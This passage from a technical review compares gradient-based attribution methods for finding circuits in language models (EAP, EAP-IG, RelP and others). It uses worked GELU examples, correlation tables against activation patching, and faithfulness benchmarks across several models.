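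Missing one essential edge can leave a method with no circuit at all. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP selected many attention heads but none of the edges that feed them. Hanna and colleagues prune such heads, which left EAP's circuit empty at 100 and 200 edges. The other methods gave a high score to the essential edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer. The experiment doesn't establish that a saturated unit caused EAP's low score for that edge.

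Their variant, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with an average. It blends the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

$$(a'_u-a_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\nabla_v L\Big(e'+\frac km(e-e')\Big).$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the original and corrupted prompts, and $m=1$ gives EAP. Some blends of the two embeddings should move a saturated unit out of its flat region, and one nonzero gradient is enough to keep the component's score from being zero.

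Hanna and colleagues used five blends and found that three were enough, far fewer than the 20 to 300 that integrated gradients usually needs. They suggest that fewer are needed because the two prompts are probably closer together than a photograph and a black image, and because an accurate integral may not matter much. The second reason fits their finding that EAP-IG's estimates do not have consistently smaller errors than EAP's. EAP-IG's advantage seems to be that it better identifies the few dozen most important edges.

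They also tried averaging just two gradients, one from each prompt, and EAP-IG clearly beat this baseline on only one task of six. GELU's shape may explain why. For a unit that moves from −3 to 3, the two gradients average exactly one half, which gives the correct change of 3. EAP-IG's five gradients give 2.39 if the original prompt is at −3 and the pre-activation moves in equal steps, because they include the original end but not the corrupted one. For a move from −3 to 1, the two-gradient average predicts a change of 2.14 when the true change is 0.85, so it can get the size wrong, but it doesn't miss the unit. It could still miss a saturated attention weight, since both gradients may be near zero.

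Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, object that methods using a straight path compute some of their few gradients in flat regions. They followed one edge on a task that asks the model to complete a sentence with the right name, and found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path, so only the middle contributed much. Their method instead builds a curved path, where each step moves from the current activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards its output under the corrupted activation.

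Near-zero gradients on part of a path correctly show that the loss is barely changing there, but they waste evaluations, which matters when there are only five. The bent path also has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues divide each step by the size of the gradient, so every step has length one, even where the gradient is tiny and its direction unreliable. They suggest this is one reason more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse. The rule as printed doesn't ensure that the path ends at the corrupted activation, and the score multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line change, so completeness no longer holds. In their tests, the method found more faithful circuits than EAP-IG but took nearly five times as long.

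Instead of adding points, a researcher can add the curvature at one point. Zhang and Wang correct attribution patching with the second-order term of the Taylor expansion,

$$\hat\Delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the patched activation. One extra backward pass supplies the term. For a large move out of saturation this can backfire, as a single GELU unit shows. At $z=-3$ the curvature is slightly negative, and the correction changes the estimate for a move to 3 from −0.07 to −0.63. Zhang and Wang provide a multi-step version for large changes, which recomputes the gradient and curvature at several points along the way. Five steps give 3.01.

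Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The score for this unit is 7.8, which correctly marks the estimate as unreliable, even though the one-step correction makes the estimate worse.

Zhang and Wang's measurements also show that a table of single units is of limited use for understanding a real component. When they corrected each neuron's score using the curvature of its own activation function, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A neuron's effect passes through many later units, any of which may be saturated.

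All of these methods can miss important components by giving them low scores, and researchers rarely recheck low-scoring components. Kramár and colleagues therefore add a test that doesn't use gradients. They patch random subsets of components together and compare the average effect of the subsets that include a given component with the average effect of those that don't. They use these differences to calculate, at a chosen confidence level, an upper bound on the effect of any component the ranking missed. Saturation can make a component's gradient misleadingly small, but it doesn't distort this test in the same way. The test does assume that the effects of patching several components roughly add up.

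## Which rule best predicts what happens when activations are replaced?

In tests on language models, relevance patching (RelP) usually predicts the results of activation patching better than plain attribution patching, especially for the outputs of MLP layers. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from holding the GELU or SiLU gate constant, because all the tests also changed how the backward pass treats normalization. An older experiment varied only the slope at activation functions, but it used image and sentiment classifiers, not transformers.

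### Removing inputs from classifiers

Ancona and colleagues tested how well attributions predict the effect of removing several inputs together, where removing an input means setting it to zero. Ideally, the attributions of any set of $n$ inputs would add up to the fall in output when all $n$ are removed:

$$\sum_{i\in\text{set}}R_i=S(x)-S(x\text{ without the set}).$$

They call this property sensitivity-$n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs in the set. When the set contains every input, the property is completeness with a reference of zero, and when it contains one input, that input's attribution must equal the effect of removing it alone. They proved that none of the methods they studied has the property for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per input cannot describe how inputs interact.

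The earlier GELU unit with two inputs of 1 and a bias of −1 shows the conflict.

| | One input removed | Both inputs removed |
|---|---|---|
| True fall in output | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Predicted by the tangent slope | 1.083 | 2.167 |
| Predicted by the secant slope | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Predicted by the constant gate | 0.841 | 1.683 |

The gate rule exactly predicts the effect of removing one of the inputs, because removing that input happens to move the pre-activation to zero. Removing both inputs together returns the unit to its reference, so the secant rule is exact in that case. A rule's accuracy therefore depends on how much the researcher replaces at once.

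Since no method could pass for every $n$, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one came. For each input, and for values of $n$ from one to about 80% of the features, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and removed each set separately. They computed the Pearson correlation between the sets' summed attributions and the resulting changes in output, and averaged it over a thousand inputs per dataset. The correlation is 1 if the summed attributions and the output changes lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

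The experiments compared four activation functions on handwritten digits: ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus. They also included two classifiers of photographs and two of film reviews. Gradient times input, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT differed only in the slopes they used at the activation functions, except in one of the film-review classifiers, an LSTM, which multiplies activations together.

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients gave very similar results on every network except the LSTM. This supports replacing the path average with the secant, which takes less computation, in networks like the others tested. The slope $f(z)/z$ failed with sigmoid and softplus units, which, unlike GELU and SiLU, are not zero at $z = 0$. On a shallow network for film reviews, all the methods agreed and their correlations were close to the maximum because the network was almost linear.

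Gradient times input, which uses the tangent at each activation, did well in at least one network. In a fully connected tanh network, it came closer than the other gradient-based methods to the effects of removing single pixels. Ancona and colleagues infer that each pixel's local gradient was close to its average gradient in that network. For larger sets of pixels, they recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP over adding up the measured effects of single removals.

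Another of their tests, on a network with sigmoid units, also shows that which method does better depends on the size of the change. They removed pixels one at a time from an image of a zero, in the order of each method's scores. At first, the output changed faster when they followed the ranking based on measuring the effect of removing each pixel alone. After about 20 pixels, the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. A method can therefore be better at finding the few most important inputs but worse at predicting the combined effect of a large group.

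### Patching eight language models

Rezaei Jafari compared RelP and attribution patching with real activation patching on indirect object identification, where the model must name the person who receives something, as in Nanda's prompts about John and Mary. The experiment used 100 prompt pairs built from templates, with the two people's roles swapped in the second prompt of each pair. The output measure was the difference between the model's logits (raw scores) for the two names.

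The patches replaced the residual stream, the output of an attention layer or the output of an MLP layer. For each kind of patch, the table gives the Pearson correlation between the estimated and real effects, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
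| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551, 0.993 | 0.961, 0.982 | 0.671, 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507, 0.967 | 0.981, 0.986 | 0.728, 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717, 0.981 | 0.933, 0.965 | 0.684, 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |

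RelP has a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching is higher by 0.017. Averaged over the eight models, the correlation for MLP outputs is 0.48 with attribution patching and 0.93 with RelP. For the residual stream, the averages are 0.61 and 0.84.

The gain for attention outputs is smaller, from 0.82 to 0.91 on average, and about 90% of it comes from GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B. In most of the other models, attribution patching was already accurate for attention outputs, so RelP had little to improve.

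The rise in correlation from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large is the most striking result, but very few bad estimates can make a correlation as low as 0.006. Suppose five components have true effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a method gets the last four exactly right but estimates the first as 15, the correlation is −0.54. The first MLP layer may have had a similar effect here. Rezaei Jafari's plots for GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-410M show RelP doing notably better at that layer, where attribution patching is less reliable. Nanda had already found the layer troublesome in GPT-2 Small, where it acts as an extension of the word embeddings. A researcher who cares mostly about later layers might therefore see a smaller benefit from RelP than the table suggests.

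A high correlation also doesn't mean that the estimates are the right size. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. This matters for RelP because its gate can underestimate small changes, as in the earlier GELU example, where its estimate was 23% too low. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using RelP to rank components than for using its scores to measure the size of their effects.

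RelP did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models. Its best correlation there was 0.622, so a straight-line fit to RelP's estimates would account for only 39% of the variance in the real effects. One model isn't enough to show that RelP gets worse as models get larger, especially since attribution patching also did poorly on Qwen2-7B. But the near-perfect results on GPT-2 Small may not hold for the much larger models that researchers now want to study.

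### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Researchers also judge attribution methods by the circuits they find. They keep the highest-scoring units, replace all the others with their average activations, and measure how much of the model's behaviour survives. Write $m(M)$ for the output measure of the full model, $m(C)$ for its value when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ for its value when every unit is averaged. The circuit's faithfulness is

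$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the full model prefers the correct answer by 3 logits, the fully averaged model by 0.5 and the circuit by 2.5, the faithfulness is 0.8. Researchers also compute the same ratio for everything outside the circuit, which should be close to 0 if the circuit contains all the units that matter. (Papers on circuits call this second measure completeness, but it has nothing to do with attributions adding up to a change in output.)

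Rezaei Jafari used this test to compare RelP with integrated gradients on Pythia-70M. The task was subject-verb agreement, in which the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". The units were features from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at a time. The experiment used 300 examples to find circuits and another 100 to test them. RelP's feature circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and finding them took one backward pass. RelP's neuron circuits were more faithful than those from integrated gradients.

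Arora and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used four kinds of sentence, from simple ones to sentences with a clause or phrase between the subject and the verb. For each kind, they used 300 pairs of prompts, one singular and one plural, to find circuits, and 40 more pairs to test them. They measured the output as the difference in logits between the singular and plural forms of the verb.

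RelP needed only about 200 neurons to reach nearly perfect scores on both measures. The model has more than 450,000 neurons at each word position. Integrated gradients needed larger circuits to do as well, even though it used ten backward passes to RelP's one. RelP also did better when Arora and colleagues scored whole MLP outputs or the residual stream. It had a slight advantage for autoencoder features of the MLP outputs and none for those of the residual stream.

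Arora and colleagues' choice of what to count as a unit also had a large effect. Earlier work had usually built circuits from the values an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. They instead used the activations inside the layer, before the final weighted sums. With integrated gradients in both cases, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Differences in circuit size between papers may therefore have little to do with the slopes they use.

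It is less obvious what RelP's advantage over integrated gradients means for predicting replacements. The version that Arora and colleagues define is IG-activations, which, with enough steps, gives exactly the effect of patching a single neuron, so no estimate could predict the patch better. If RelP still finds better circuits, either ten steps are too few or a good circuit is not simply a list of the neurons with the largest single effects. The second explanation is plausible, because the circuit test replaces nearly every neuron at once, and neurons that matter little alone may matter a lot together. (If the software moves a whole layer's activations together, integrated gradients estimates something else again.)

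Arora and colleagues repeated the test without the second prompt of each pair, using zero as the reference for every neuron. RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The zero-reference score is the version of RelP's score that their completeness proof supports.

They also scored the connections between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they compared integrated gradients with two versions of RelP, one of which blocks the gradient at the MLP layers between the two connected neurons. The blocked version did best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections. Blocking removes the activation functions between the two neurons, so this version depends on fewer frozen gates. Its better result doesn't show that the gates are inaccurate, though, because a circuit already includes separate connections through the neurons in between, and the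 unblocked version may count the same influence more than once.

### Circuits built from heads and MLP layers

RelP's advantage nearly disappears in a benchmark that uses larger components. Arora and colleagues tested RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where each method is used to find circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers. The score is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, taken over all circuit sizes. Lower scores are better, and a random choice of components scores 0.74. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1. The plain gradient is edge attribution patching, and one version of integrated gradients varies the inputs while the other varies the activations.

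| Task | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients, inputs | Integrated gradients, activations | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice about colours | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Easy science questions | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Hard science questions | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

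Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method on this benchmark in their main text, but it ties with the plain gradient on average. RelP alone scores highest only on the hard science questions, and the plain gradient does better on the easy ones and on multiple choice. The comparison may also favour RelP slightly, because they report the best of several RelP variants and take the other methods' scores from the benchmark's original paper.

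This tie doesn't contradict RelP's large gains elsewhere. Every method in the table is already almost perfect on the first two tasks. The benchmark also tests whether a method ranks components well enough to build a faithful circuit, and a method can do that while misjudging the size of many effects. Still, RelP's four changes to this model's backward pass, taken together, did not improve the average score. Unless some of the changes cancelled each other out, the slope at SiLU had little effect on this test.

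In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared RelP with EAP-IG, the version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several blends of two prompts. They ran the comparison on six tasks and five models with two to four billion parameters, using 1,000 examples of each task to find circuits and 200 to test them. They kept the top 10% of components for each example, and a task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples. They did the same with individual MLP neurons.

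They tested a circuit by setting its activations to zero and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random control of the same size and mix of components. The circuit's necessity is the difference between the two drops, divided by the model's original accuracy. If a model starts at 80% and falls to 70% without the control but to 30% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. They also measured specificity, which is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit than when they remove another task's.

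| Average over models and tasks | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity, heads and MLP layers | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Necessity, neurons | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity, heads and MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Specificity, neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The top row may be weaker evidence against RelP than it appears, because EAP-IG's circuits often contain nearly all of a model's MLP layers, which makes a fair control impossible. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, its circuits for addition contain all 28 MLP layers, so a control drawn from the rest of the model has none to remove. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits contain between 20 and 24 of the 26 MLP layers on average, depending on the task. Some of the gap between 0.56 and 0.11 may come from comparing a model without MLP layers with one that still has most of them. The low specificity of EAP-IG's circuits fits this explanation, since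 disabling most of the MLP layers would harm any task.

Controls are easier to match for neurons because each model has more than 200,000 neurons. In that comparison, EAP-IG and RelP are almost equal. When Li and Subramani replaced the activations with averages instead of zeros, EAP-IG stayed at 0.49 and RelP fell slightly, to 0.45. Arora and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear advantage for RelP on neurons, but they used a different version of integrated gradients and measured logit differences instead of accuracy.

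The two methods also disagreed about which components matter. Their scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Of the heads and MLP layers in either method's circuit for a task, only 23% were in both circuits, and for neurons the figure was 16%. By comparison, EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their components, so at this level, changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. A circuit found with only one method may therefore reflect the method as much as the model.

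### Has anyone isolated the activation rule?

In the language-model experiments, RelP differs from competing methods in more than its slope at activation functions. The table lists what each group changed in the backward pass. The half rule stops a gated layer from counting its credit twice.

| Experiment | Normalization | Attention weights | GELU or SiLU gate | Half rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei Jafari, GPT-2 and Pythia | frozen | ordinary gradient | frozen | not needed |
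| Rezaei Jafari, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 | frozen | ordinary gradient | frozen | yes |
| Arora and colleagues | frozen | frozen | frozen | yes |
| Li and Subramani | frozen | frozen | frozen | yes |

None of these experiments changes only the activation rule. Li and Subramani's comparison is the hardest to interpret because EAP-IG also averages gradients over five points, while RelP uses one backward pass on the corrupted prompt. The GPT-2 and Pythia results come closest to isolating the rule, since only two things changed. Separating their effects would require two more runs, one that freezes only the normalization factors and one that freezes only GELU's gate.

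Some indirect evidence about normalization comes from researchers who removed layer normalization from the GPT-2 models by fine-tuning them while replacing each layer's scaling factor with a constant. These models predict text almost as well as the originals. The researchers then compared attribution patching with real patching on indirect object identification, in GPT-2 Small and in its version without normalization. They expected removing normalization to improve attribution patching, but it did not. They concluded that the main obstacle must be the network's other nonlinear parts, such as the attention softmax and the MLP layers.

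This weakens the idea that RelP works mainly because it freezes normalization. RelP does not modify the softmax in GPT-2, so if normalization is not responsible for the gain, the change at GELU is the only remaining explanation. But removing normalization from a model is different from freezing it in the backward pass of a model that still normalizes. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the model does the task, and the two rules could produce most of the gain only when combined.

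RelP's gains are about twice as large for MLP outputs as for the residual stream, which is weak evidence that frozen normalization does not explain its success. Nanda's analysis predicts that normalization will cause the most trouble when a patch replaces the whole residual stream, and less when it replaces one component's output, so freezing it should help most for the residual stream. However, attribution patching is so unreliable at the first MLP layer that this layer may lower its correlation for MLP outputs as a whole, which could account for RelP's larger gains there.

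The arithmetic of a single unit doesn't settle the question either, because in the earlier examples the gate was closer than the tangent for large moves of a GELU unit, but the tangent was far more accurate for a small one. The gate's advantage in a deep network might come from its limited range, since products of many gates can't grow or change sign as products of tangent slopes can. This difference would make attribution patching noisier even if the gate weren't accurate for any single unit. That is a reasonable guess, but none of these experiments tests it.

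Comparing the accuracy of RelP and attribution patching on the models without normalization would isolate the effect of the activation rule, because the two methods would differ there only in the slope at GELU. Results for individual layers of the ordinary models would also help. GPT-2 has no activation functions after its last MLP layer, only a final normalization, so if RelP beats attribution patching on that layer's output, the GELU rule can't be the reason.

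There is even less evidence for the secant. Ancona and colleagues tested it on image and text classifiers, but none of the language-model experiments uses the secant slope between the two prompts at each GELU or SiLU unit. Testing this would need no extra model runs, because attribution patching already runs the model on both prompts and could save the pre-activations from each.

The secant's accuracy would probably depend on the size of the patch. If a patch replaced the whole residual stream at every position in the prompt, every later unit would move to its value on the other prompt. Secant slopes, with complete rules for attention and normalization, would then predict the change in output exactly. Replacing a single neuron or attention head moves most later units only a small part of that distance, so the tangent could easily be more accurate. An experiment would therefore have to report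 large and small patches separately, since an average over both could hide the difference.
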